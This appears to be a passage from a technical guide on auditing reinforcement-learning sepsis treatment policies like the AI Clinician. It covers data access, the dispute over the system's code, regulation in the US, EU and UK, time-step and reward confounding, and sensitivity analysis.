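Credentialed databases give an auditor the most freedom. To use MIMIC-III, a researcher completes a course on research ethics and signs an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. Two researchers with access can discuss a particular stay by its identifier, but they cannot show it to a hospital committee whose members have no access. The database's owners shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, so an auditor can't easily tell whether a patient arrived before or after a change in sepsis guidelines.

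In a secure analysis environment, the records stay on the holder's computers. The auditor logs in to work on them, and staff check every table before it leaves. To protect privacy, staff usually remove small counts, which can hide the unsupported actions the auditor is looking for. At the roughly 330 steps per state estimated above for MIMIC-III, a rule that suppresses counts below 10 hides a recommended action whenever doctors chose it in fewer than about 3 percent of the steps. The auditor and the holder can agree beforehand that staff will release the number of suppressed rows and the total deaths in the states those rows belong to, since both totals should be large enough to identify nobody.

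Some data holders run an outside researcher's program and return only the totals. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English general-practice records, researchers develop their code on dummy data and never see the real records. This works well for recalculating the weights or comparing a policy with simple ones, but poorly for finding anything unexpected, because the auditor has to know in advance what to look for. Few people would write a check for eRI's thousands of norepinephrine labels, for example, before seeing the database.

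Synthetic records describe artificial patients generated by a model of the real ones. An auditor can use them to get an audit program running before sending it to the data holder. Like the ICU-Sepsis simulator, they can't show what happens after a treatment that doctors rarely gave. A policy value calculated from them describes the synthetic patients and may not hold for real ones. The more closely the records match the real data, the greater the risk that they reproduce a real person's record.

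In practice, an auditor could combine these by debugging the code on synthetic records, having the data holder run it on everyone's records, and then spending a few days in a secure environment reading the trajectories that the results flag.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician's code

On 31 October 2018, shortly after the AI Clinician article appeared online, Jeter and colleagues asked its authors for the code and data used to train the system, which the authors had offered in the article on request. The authors replied that the code would appear on their website. Jeter and colleagues received a link on 4 February 2019, 96 days after asking, and posted their critique four days later. They still complain in the main text that the code was unavailable, but acknowledge the link in a note at the end.

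The developers said in March 2019 that a very large number of people had asked for the code, so they built a public website to serve everyone at once. The site went online in January 2019, and they then sent the link to everyone who had written, including Jeter. The dates in the two accounts are compatible. Three months is a long wait for code that a published article describes as available, but it isn't evidence of concealment.

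They disagree more seriously about what the release contained. Jeter and colleagues described it as MATLAB code for reproducing "parts" of the work. They doubted that anyone could rebuild the exact cohort without more guidance, for example on how the developers handled missing values and which infusions in MIMIC-III they counted. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that they had released all the code, the preprocessing steps and the database queries, and said that well over a dozen preprints had already used their sepsis dataset. This suggests that other groups could work with the material, but not that any of them reproduced the published policy.

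Neither side mentioned a list of the included MIMIC-III stays. Any credentialed researcher could have used one to check a rebuilt cohort patient by patient, so the fourth request includes it. Even perfect code would not have let outsiders reproduce the external test, because they could not run it on the same patients' data.

Publication practice has improved in places. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) comes with public code for its sepsis model and the model's retrospective evaluation. It also comes with the full de-identified responses to its survey, which are much easier to share than hospital records.

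### United States

A treatment policy's position in US law depends on whether it counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software for health professionals from that definition. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
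2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The current official interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. The FDA issued this version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier.

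For the fourth condition, FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software. The account should describe the data well enough for professionals to judge whether the data represent their own patients. It should also report study results and identify any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also alert the user when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

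One of the guidance's examples involves a disclosure similar to an aggregate report. A program recommends follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and gives summary performance figures. FDA considers this insufficient because the doctor doesn't know exactly which inputs the program used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation.

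A sepsis policy could disclose all of that and still fail the fourth condition. FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that FDA previously dealt with urgency under the third condition. Moving it to the fourth leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged, and FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

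In FDA's examples, an alarm for sepsis is a device, and so is software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, which FDA also classes as time-critical. But software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluids is not a device if it meets the fourth condition.

The AI Clinician recommends one pair of doses every four hours for patients who may be deteriorating, so in the United States it would almost certainly be a device. It would also fail the third condition, which FDA interprets as excluding software that gives a specific treatment output or directive. FDA makes an allowance when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that would be hard to argue for fluid doses in sepsis, and the software would still have to meet the other conditions.

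Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, described a related dilemma with the AI Clinician. The system adds little if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, but if they accept its advice blindly, they have less control over the treatment and less understanding of it. Fuller disclosure helps only if doctors have time to use it.

FDA's disclosure recommendations are aimed at software that would be exempt from device regulation, and a sepsis policy probably wouldn't be. Its maker would submit evidence to FDA, whose reviewers can ask for more, but the public normally sees only a summary. Outside auditors, such as doctors and independent researchers, have no general right to the importance weights or the table of recommendations. They can still cite the mammogram example when a developer says that summary performance should be enough.

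Parts of this may change. In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI, which could affect treatment policies built on language models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

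### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives assessors much clearer rights to data and models, but its high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the start date of the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that these products include medical devices.

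Until then, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies. It places software in one of the two highest risk classes if decisions based on the software's advice could cause death or a serious deterioration in health. A sepsis dosing policy would qualify, so its maker would need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that certifies products. Because such a device needs third-party assessment, it also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

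From August 2028, three parts of the AI Act will matter most to an audit.

The first is technical documentation, in which Annex IV to the Act requires developers to record what the system is designed to optimise, the main design choices and assumptions, where the data came from, and how they tested the system, with signed and dated test reports. For a treatment policy, this should cover the reward and much of the fourth request. Annex IV doesn't mention effective sample size or the number of patients who received each recommended action, so an assessor would have to ask for them.

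The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and developers and users must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to link a recommendation to survival at 90 days, but too short for an annual review unless the hospital keeps the logs longer. A useful log would include the patient's measurements as the policy received them, the recommendation and the software version. For medical devices, the Act doesn't specify most of these details.

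Under Annex VII, notified bodies get full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate, and can require further tests. They can access the trained model and its parameters only if they give reasons and have exhausted other reasonable ways of checking the product. Public market-surveillance authorities have similar powers over documents and data, and can obtain source code under strict conditions. Both must protect confidential information. Hospitals receive instructions for use, and outside researchers have no comparable right of access.

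The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the requirements in 2028 may be narrower than the 2024 text suggests. The amendment also lets notified bodies already designated under device law assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the device rules apply, and bodies that want to continue will need designation under the AI Act.

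### United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The regulations derive from older EU directives that put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes that require independent assessment. An auditor should ask which class the manufacturer chose and why, because the class determines whether anyone independent has examined the evidence. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators were still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI.

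Two separate National Health Service (NHS) standards in England are more useful to an auditor. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, and DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs the software to do the same for its own setting. A registered clinician must oversee each process. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a hospital should check the current edition.

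Habli and colleagues describe a safety case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. For a sepsis policy, the hazard log should include failures such as withholding vasopressors from a patient in shock, with their causes and the measures against them. Habli and colleagues warn that most safety cases are static documents, but clinical practice and learned systems change. They also argue that nobody can assure an advisory system in isolation, because its safety depends on the clinician who uses it.

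The standards don't require any particular off-policy evaluation or entitle outsiders to see the documents. Reviewers can request material from NHS bodies under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, although exemptions for commercial interests may apply. The hospital is in a stronger position, because it needs the manufacturer's safety evidence to write its own case. Any hospital, whatever the local law, can also make all six requests a condition of purchase.

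### Reporting guidelines

Medical journals often ask authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what an article should contain. Three such guidelines cover different stages of clinical AI research.

| Guideline | Written for | Most useful to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test a prediction model | The full model specification, the availability of data and code, and performance in key subgroups |
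| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use of decision support in live care | How clinicians used the advice, and what errors and harms occurred |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of an AI intervention | The software version, how inputs and outputs were handled, analysis of errors, and access to the code |

TRIPOD+AI is the closest fit for a retrospective report, but it was written for prediction models. A developer can check a predicted death against the record, but can't check a treatment policy's recommended dose this way if the patient never received it. A report could therefore complete every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still omit the discount factor, the distribution of weights and the support for each recommended action. DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI don't include these items either, because they cover studies in which clinicians already have the advice.

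The checklists also govern what authors report rather than what they release. For code, a statement that it is unavailable can satisfy the item.

Guidance specific to reinforcement learning has existed since January 2019, when Gottesman and colleagues published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. This short article gives researchers and reviewers three main questions: whether the system had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how much data really supports the learned policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended with future patients. The second and third requests in the list above address the amount of supporting data, and the sixth helps with missing information. The article is not an itemised checklist like the other three, and it sets no format for reporting weights or support. The EQUATOR Network keeps a public library of health-research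 reporting guidelines, where an editor can look for a newer one before deciding what to require from authors.

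## How to repeat the evaluation with patient records

An auditor who has obtained the trajectories and the records behind them should first try to reproduce the published policy value using the developers' choices. The auditor can then change those choices one at a time: the length of the time step, the summary of the patient's condition, the reward, and the assumption that doctors based their decisions only on information in the records.

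Each change allows two tests. The first keeps the audited policy fixed and re-estimates its value, which checks the estimate. The second trains a new policy and compares its recommendations with the original ones, which checks whether the advice depends on arbitrary choices. An analysis that changes both the policy and the evaluation method can't show which one changed the result.

### Time steps

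Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg for an hour and a half, then falls to 50 for half an hour. A nurse starts a vasopressor, and the pressure returns to 75 for the last two hours of the four-hour step. The average is 72, above the usual minimum of 65, so the summary shows a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor but not the fall that prompted the treatment. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a policy could learn from such steps to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

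Komorowski and colleagues accepted the coarse time steps as a compromise with the available data, and said later versions might use shorter ones. Laboratory results often arrive hours apart, so shorter steps leave more gaps for developers to fill.

A common remedy is to take the measurements from the step before the one in which doctors gave the treatment, so that the drug's effect doesn't appear among the reasons for giving it. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) is about this kind of misalignment in sepsis policies. But the remedy can create the opposite error. In the example, the policy's input would show the normal pressure of the previous four hours, then the vasopressor, and then a step containing the fall to 50, so the low pressure would look like a result of the drug.

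Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured this error in intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They paired glucose measurements with the changes in insulin rate they led to. Dividing the records into time steps made the insulin change appear to come before the measurement in more than 70 percent of the pairs they examined, and longer steps reversed more pairs. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

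To see how such distortions affect a policy, the researchers ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies. They generated the historical records with a trained program that adjusted insulin at irregular times, in place of a clinician. They then prepared four versions of these records: unprocessed, resampled every 10 minutes, summarised in two-hour steps, and summarised in four-hour steps. They trained three algorithms on each version and used the resulting policies to treat the virtual patients.

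All the policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than policies trained on the unprocessed records. Policies trained on two-hour steps did better, but none beat the clinician. Two of the three algorithms clearly outperformed the clinician when trained on unprocessed records, while the third only imitates the recorded treatment.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the damage, and on the two-hour and four-hour data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. If a four-hour summary makes a harmful dose look beneficial, the learning algorithm selects that dose, and an evaluation fitted to the same summaries also rates it as beneficial. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the error, because their records were processed the same way.

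The 10-minute version gave fairly accurate predictions, but most policies trained on it still did worse than the clinician. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies had learned to rely on correcting the dose every 10 minutes, which they could not do in use.

The 60 percent figure doesn't apply to sepsis. The simulated clinician's decision times were random, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The trial also didn't test algorithms like the AI Clinician's, which uses an estimated table of movements between states to plan. But the retrospective test's failure applies more widely, because any evaluation that uses distorted records can produce distorted results.

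Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times between decisions. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already objected to reshaping medical data to fit equal steps. In a semi-Markov model, each decision has its own duration, and the target for fitting Q becomes

r + γ^τ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward collected until the next decision, τ is the time until that decision, and s′ and a′ are the patient's next state and treatment. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

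### Shorter steps leave fewer usable patients

Simply repeating the evaluation with one-hour steps brings back the shortage of matching patients, because a stay then contains four times as many decisions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared four step lengths on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Their reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting in the evaluation, so a policy's value is its estimated survival percentage. The recorded value for clinicians was 94.09. These are the results for policies trained and tested at the same step length:

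| Step length | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2% (92.6 to 97.1) | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9% (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1% (92.0 to 95.7) | 306 |

The test set held about 2,760 stays. Estimated survival rises as the steps get shorter, but every interval includes the clinicians' figure, and the highest estimate is based on the least data. Sun and Tang also tested each policy on data cut into the other step lengths, and concluded that one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall. The pattern changed when they used a neural network to model the clinicians' choices during training. These results are a good reason to question the four-hour convention but don't establish which step length is best for patients.

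An auditor can learn more from a few direct checks:

- Count the vasopressor starts in steps with a normal average pressure, then see how many followed a reading below 65. A high share means that the records have separated the treatment from its reason.
- Move the start of the four-hour grid by one, two and three hours and apply the unchanged policy to the same patients. Their condition doesn't depend on where the grid begins, so large changes in the recommended doses are a fault.
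- Estimate the value again using only measurements taken before each dose.
- Convert the discount factor when changing the step. Over 72 hours, a factor of 0.99 per four-hour step reduces a survivor's score from 100 to 83, but the same factor per one-hour step reduces it to 49.

### The summary of the patient's condition

The clustering that produces the AI Clinician's 750 states is another arbitrary choice. Gottesman and colleagues reran the clustering in a simpler pipeline from new random starts, and the resulting policies agreed only 26 percent of the time. When they also doubled the number of clusters from 100 to 200, agreement fell to 14 percent. Two policies that chose uniformly at random among 25 actions would agree 4 percent of the time.

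These percentages count only exact matches, so a difference between two neighbouring fluid doses counts as much as a difference between no vasopressor and the maximum dose. An auditor who repeats the test should report large differences separately and count patient steps rather than clusters, so that each condition is weighted by how often it occurs.

The AI Clinician's design makes this test easier than usual. According to Jeter and colleagues, each of the 500 candidate models had its own states and table of movements between them. An auditor can compare what all 500 would recommend for one patient at one step. If 480 withhold vasopressors, the advice is stable, but if they divide evenly, the published recommendation depends on which model happened to score best. Stable advice can still be wrong, since all 500 learned from the same hospital's records.

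Policies that use a neural network instead of clusters have the same problem. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) varied the data preparation and modelling decisions behind a neural-network policy for sepsis and found the policy sensitive to them in every case. One of those decisions was the time step, and Sun and Tang report that moving to one-hour steps changed the policy significantly.

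A stable summary can also leave out something important. Jeter and colleagues object that the AI Clinician's states describe a patient's current condition but not how it is changing. A patient whose blood pressure has dropped from 90 to 70 and one whose blood pressure has risen from 55 to 70 may fall in the same state, though a doctor would treat them differently. Gottesman and colleagues similarly ask whether the summary should include the last vasopressor dose, the total so far, or every dose given.

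The auditor can use the records to test whether the states leave out a confounder. Within each state, the auditor checks whether the previous step's measurements still help to predict both what the doctors did and whether the patient survived. If they do, the state has dropped a confounder that the database contains, and the developers could restore it.

### Short-term and long-term rewards

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival. Jeter and colleagues argued that this reward is poorly suited to fluids and vasopressors, which correct low blood pressure over minutes or hours but don't treat the infection. A policy that gets no reward for restoring blood pressure may never learn how these treatments affect it, and may give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

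Komorowski and colleagues replied that nobody knows which blood pressure is best. Trials comparing different targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and another trial was then testing a lower target. They also argued that doctors already give too much weight to short-term goals, and wrote that senior doctors often warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". As an example, they described doctors giving extra fluid to raise urine output when the fluid may harm the organs later.

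Survival is the right standard, but it provides little information about each decision. Gottesman and colleagues note that a sepsis patient may go through 20 decisions before the single outcome is known, whereas a diabetes policy could earn a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range. Developers can therefore reasonably add short-term rewards during training. An audit should still judge every policy by survival and report blood pressure and organ function separately. Readers can then see when a policy improves blood pressure but not estimated survival.

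### The stroke registry study

Survival and disability also depend heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how much an estimated gain can depend on how the reward accounts for this initial severity. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, used a Korean stroke registry of 129,033 patients and based the main analysis on 44,894 treated after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

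The standard reward used disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Each point of disability lowered the reward by one-sixth of a unit. Death carried an extra penalty, and near-complete recovery added a bonus. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the learned policy an advantage of 0.0069 over the doctors (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened early, and the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

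Despite the low p-value, 0.0101 units is only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale. Clinicians usually regard one full point as the smallest important difference.

Rhee next trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 characteristics other than treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the outcome. Suppose the model predicts a disability of 4 for a severe case and 1 for a mild one, and both patients end at 2. The original reward is the same for both. The new reward is +0.33 for the severe case, who did two points better than predicted, and −0.17 for the mild case, who did one point worse. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening the same way.

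| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 (+0.0001 to +0.0140) |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 (+0.0058 to +0.0145) |
| The same, with baseline prognosis removed from disability only | −0.0065 (−0.0111 to −0.0019) |
| Baseline prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 (−0.0024 to +0.0075) |

The last result has a p-value of 0.291, so the apparent advantage is no longer distinguishable from zero. In an analysis of disability after one year, the estimate similarly fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee calls the cause *reward-embedded confounding*. The reward carries information about the patient's initial severity, which then appears in the evaluation as a false benefit of treatment.

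The collapse shows that the gain was fragile, but it is weaker evidence that the gain came from poor adjustment for severity. Subtracting a prediction based only on admission data should not change the gap between two fixed policies, because both start with the same patients and the same average amount comes off each value. If the gap does change, the evaluation may have adjusted poorly for severity, or something besides the subtraction may have changed.

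In this study, the policy and other parts of the reward also changed. The effective sample size was 0.21 percent of patients under the standard reward and 2.5 percent after the correction. Importance weights don't depend on the reward, so these figures must come from two different policies. The corrected reward also omitted the extra penalty for death and the bonus for good recovery. An auditor can run a cleaner version by keeping the policy and the rest of the reward fixed, subtracting the prediction at the first step so that discounting affects everyone equally, and repeating the evaluation. A clear change in the gap would then point to the evaluation itself.

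### Direct Q-values and the six-step checklist

Rhee also compared fitted Q-evaluation with direct Q-values, which are the learning algorithm's predictions of how well its chosen treatments will do. Across about 450 training runs, the direct values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Like model-based estimates, direct values tend to be too high because the algorithm evaluates its own choices. Fitted Q-evaluation removes some of this bias by training a new model to evaluate a fixed policy.

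Importance weighting was not a usable alternative. The effective sample size was 0.21 percent, or about 94 of the 44,894 patients, even though the policy made only two decisions for each. This was mainly because the policy often recommended an anticoagulant alone for patients with an irregular heartbeat, a treatment that doctors gave to only 2.5 percent of all patients. The largest weight was close to 10¹⁵.

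From this experience, Rhee drew up a six-step checklist:

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large | Direct values were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Require an effective sample size of at least 10 percent of patients before using importance weights | Failed, at 0.21 percent |
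| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding | Passed, at 18.37 |
| 4 | Remove baseline prognosis from the reward | The gain fell to +0.0025 |
| 5 | Compare the result with methods that don't use reinforcement learning | An estimated statin benefit shrank by 75 to 90 percent after the same correction, and no treatment comparison showed a significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic stroke |
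| 6 | Check whether differences between subgroups are stable | A pattern by stroke severity remained, but a pattern by hospital disappeared |

The order is useful, but two of the checks need care. An estimate that passes the first can still be unreliable, since fitted Q-evaluation gave far too optimistic results in the simulated insulin trial. For the second, the number of patients is more informative than a percentage, because 10 percent of 44,894 would be ample but 10 percent of a 300-patient test set would be only 30 patients.

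Rhee applied the checklist to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician study. None reported fitted Q-evaluation or the checks in steps 4 to 6, so that evidence is missing. The 5-to-131-fold overestimate is not evidence about the AI Clinician's value, however, because that value came from importance weighting.

The study has other limits, most of which Rhee acknowledges:

- All the patients came from 20 large Korean hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which left the policy little room for improvement.
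- Over 98 percent of the recorded features didn't change between the two decisions, so the problem was close to a single decision.
- The correction may remove part of a real treatment benefit, because baseline characteristics also predict who gets treated. Rhee puts this loss at no more than 27 percent, which would raise an estimate of 0.0033 (with only the disability part corrected) to about 0.0045.
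- Disability at three months is a weak measure of drugs given mainly to prevent another stroke.
- Patients without a recorded outcome had been more severely ill, and the analysis excluded them.
- Nobody has yet tested the checklist on other data.

### Why a high E-value gave no protection

The stroke result had an E-value of 18.37 and seemed almost immune to hidden confounding, since only a factor very strongly linked to both treatment and outcome could explain it away. Rhee explains that the E-value concerns factors missing from the data, whereas the severity used in the reward was recorded.

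There is also a simpler reason. An E-value starts from a risk ratio, and the stroke study had only a difference between two policy values. Rhee converted one into the other with

risk ratio = exp(gain / standard error)

The risk ratio of 9.4, and hence the E-value of 18.37, comes from dividing the gain of 0.0101 by its standard error of about 0.0045. This measures how precise the estimate is rather than how large the benefit is, so a bigger study of the same tiny benefit would produce a higher E-value. When Rhee calculated the standard error by treating all 15 repetitions of the analysis as independent, instead of only three, the E-value for the same gain rose to 302.

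Rhee describes the conversion as non-standard and probably too high. For a continuous outcome, the risk ratio is usually approximated as exp(0.91d), where d is the difference measured in standard deviations. Treating the whole gain as disability gives a difference of 0.06 points, and the standard deviation in this cohort was 1.7 points, so d is about 0.036. The risk ratio is then 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2. Even a weak unmeasured factor could therefore account for the original result, so an auditor should always ask how the developers obtained the risk ratio.

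### Bounding the effect of unmeasured confounding

A covariate balance check can reveal some problems, though no test can prove that the records contain every confounder. If the model of doctors' behaviour is right, weighting should make treated and untreated patients similar in every recorded characteristic, so a remaining difference means the model is wrong or incomplete. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied such checks to studies of learned treatment policies. They concluded that either the studies have a high risk of bias or the available checks are inadequate for them, and that in either case the findings can't be considered statistically robust.

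A sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to overturn the result. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) describes this strength with a number, Γ (gamma). Two patients with identical records may differ in something only the doctor could see, and Γ is the largest factor by which their odds of getting a particular treatment can then differ. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding, and a Γ of 2 means the odds can be up to twice as high for one patient as for the other.

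Suppose 200 patients have identical records. Doctors treated 100 of them, and 80 survived. They left the other 100 untreated, and 70 survived. The audited policy would treat everyone. If there is no hidden confounding, its survival rate is 80 percent, compared with 75 percent under the doctors' decisions.

Eighty of the treated patients survived, and the only uncertainty is how many of the other 100 patients would have survived if treated. The treated patients' odds of survival were 4 to 1. With a Γ of 2, the odds for the others could be anywhere from 2 to 1 up to 8 to 1, which means 67 to 89 survivors. Overall survival under the policy is therefore between 73 and 84 percent. The lower limit is below the recorded 75 percent, so confounding of this strength could erase the policy's advantage. The lower limit equals 75 percent when Γ is about 1.7, a threshold called the *design sensitivity*.

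A cruder method divides every good outcome's weight by Γ, which gives a lower limit of 40 percent here. Survival can't be that low, since the 80 treated survivors already make up 40 percent of the 200 patients and some of the others would also live. Namkoong and colleagues developed a method that gives tighter limits when later decisions follow the confounded one. They tested it in a sepsis simulator with hidden confounding at a Γ of 5, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Their limits showed that the antibiotic policy was better up to a Γ of 5.6, while the crude limits showed this only up to 1.75.

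The method assumes that hidden factors influenced one known decision. This is plausible for first-dose antibiotics, but less so for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly after looking at the patient. Small amounts of confounding then multiply. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, the treatment does nothing, and half the patients will do well regardless. With a Γ of 2, doctors treat the patients with a good prognosis 59 percent of the time at each step and the others 41 percent of the time. After one step, 59 percent of treated patients do well. After 14 steps (the AI Clinician's average), 99 percent of the patients treated at every step do well. An evaluation that ignores the hidden prognosis would make a useless treatment look nearly perfect, and more data would not correct the error.

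Later researchers have developed methods for longer courses of treatment, including a 2020 method by Kallus and Zhou for problems with no fixed end. For a policy like the AI Clinician, an auditor can instead estimate what would happen if patients got the recommended treatment at one chosen step and their doctors made every later decision. Only the chosen step then needs weighting, so hidden confounding can't multiply across steps. The estimate covers one recommendation rather than the full course, but its limits can be narrow enough to be useful.

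The auditor still has to decide which values of Γ are realistic. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who make such treatment decisions. The auditor can also get a benchmark from the records. If leaving lactate out of the model of doctors' behaviour changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5 for otherwise similar patients, an unrecorded sign as influential as lactate would correspond to a Γ of about 1.5. A result with a design sensitivity of 1.2 would not be robust to such a sign.

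## How to examine individual recommendations and count dangerous ones

An auditor can learn what a policy would advise for the next patient only by examining its individual recommendations. The policy value doesn't provide this information, even if it holds up under changes of time step, reward and statistical method. Reading a few recommendations closely shows what kinds of mistake the policy makes, and the auditor can then count how often they occur across the whole cohort.

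### What a feature-importance chart leaves out

The AI Clinician's developers published one account of how their policy chooses treatments, the feature-importance chart. They based it on random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees by vote.

Jeter and colleagues objected with an invented "policy-X", which treats most patients as doctors do but withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The chart for policy-X would rank those illnesses highly but give no clinical reason for any treatment the policy recommends to everyone else. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the example shows why the chart is appropriate, since they wanted to learn which variables lead to a decision to give or withhold a drug.

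The chart would draw attention to the right variable, but it doesn't show the direction of the effect. A policy that gave extra treatment to patients with many illnesses would produce the same tall bar as policy-X. A reader would see that the policy takes other illnesses into account, which sounds sensible, but couldn't tell that it leaves those patients untreated. The chart can't reveal an overdose either, because the forest predicts only whether the patient gets the drug.

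The two sides also disagreed about why the policy's chart differs from the doctors' chart. Jeter and colleagues attributed the difference to random variation in the forests. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the charts should differ because the two forests predict different things. That is right in principle, but a reader still needs to know how much the ranking would change if the developers ran everything again. Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, tested this for a later sepsis policy by training it ten times and ranking the features each time. The rankings were so unstable that many features could have swapped places, and the features with the highest average scores varied most. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the ten policies, but a chart from a single run is still weak evidence. Carey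 and colleagues concluded that the method was not useful for evaluating their model.

Newer tools test more specifically how the recommendations change when the policy loses access to one measurement. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied this test to a policy trained on the ICU-Sepsis simulator. The policy had the highest survival the simulator allows, so its value did not reveal a problem. Yet it relied mostly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. This is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove harm, because past doses are themselves a sign of severity, and a policy in the simulator only has to distinguish about 700 fixed patient profiles. Real patients don't fit fixed profiles, so a shortcut that works in the simulator could fail in a hospital.

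### The patient left untreated

Jeter and colleagues' most striking evidence came from a single patient. They plotted the recommendations of their rebuilt AI Clinician, which had scored well above the doctors, beside the doctors' doses and the patient's blood pressure. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

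Besides pointing out that this was a different model, Komorowski and colleagues made several objections:

- Jeter and colleagues had "cherry-picked" one trajectory.
- Even with the right model, they did not accept "proof-by-example", because living systems always produce outliers.
- The patient was odd. The doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor dose, probably for reasons outside the data, and perhaps the patient should not have been in the training set.
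- A cohort like Jeter and colleagues', in which everyone received both drugs, has limited clinical use, since one of the hardest decisions is when to start a drug at all.

They added that they were not claiming to have excluded such odd patients from their own data.

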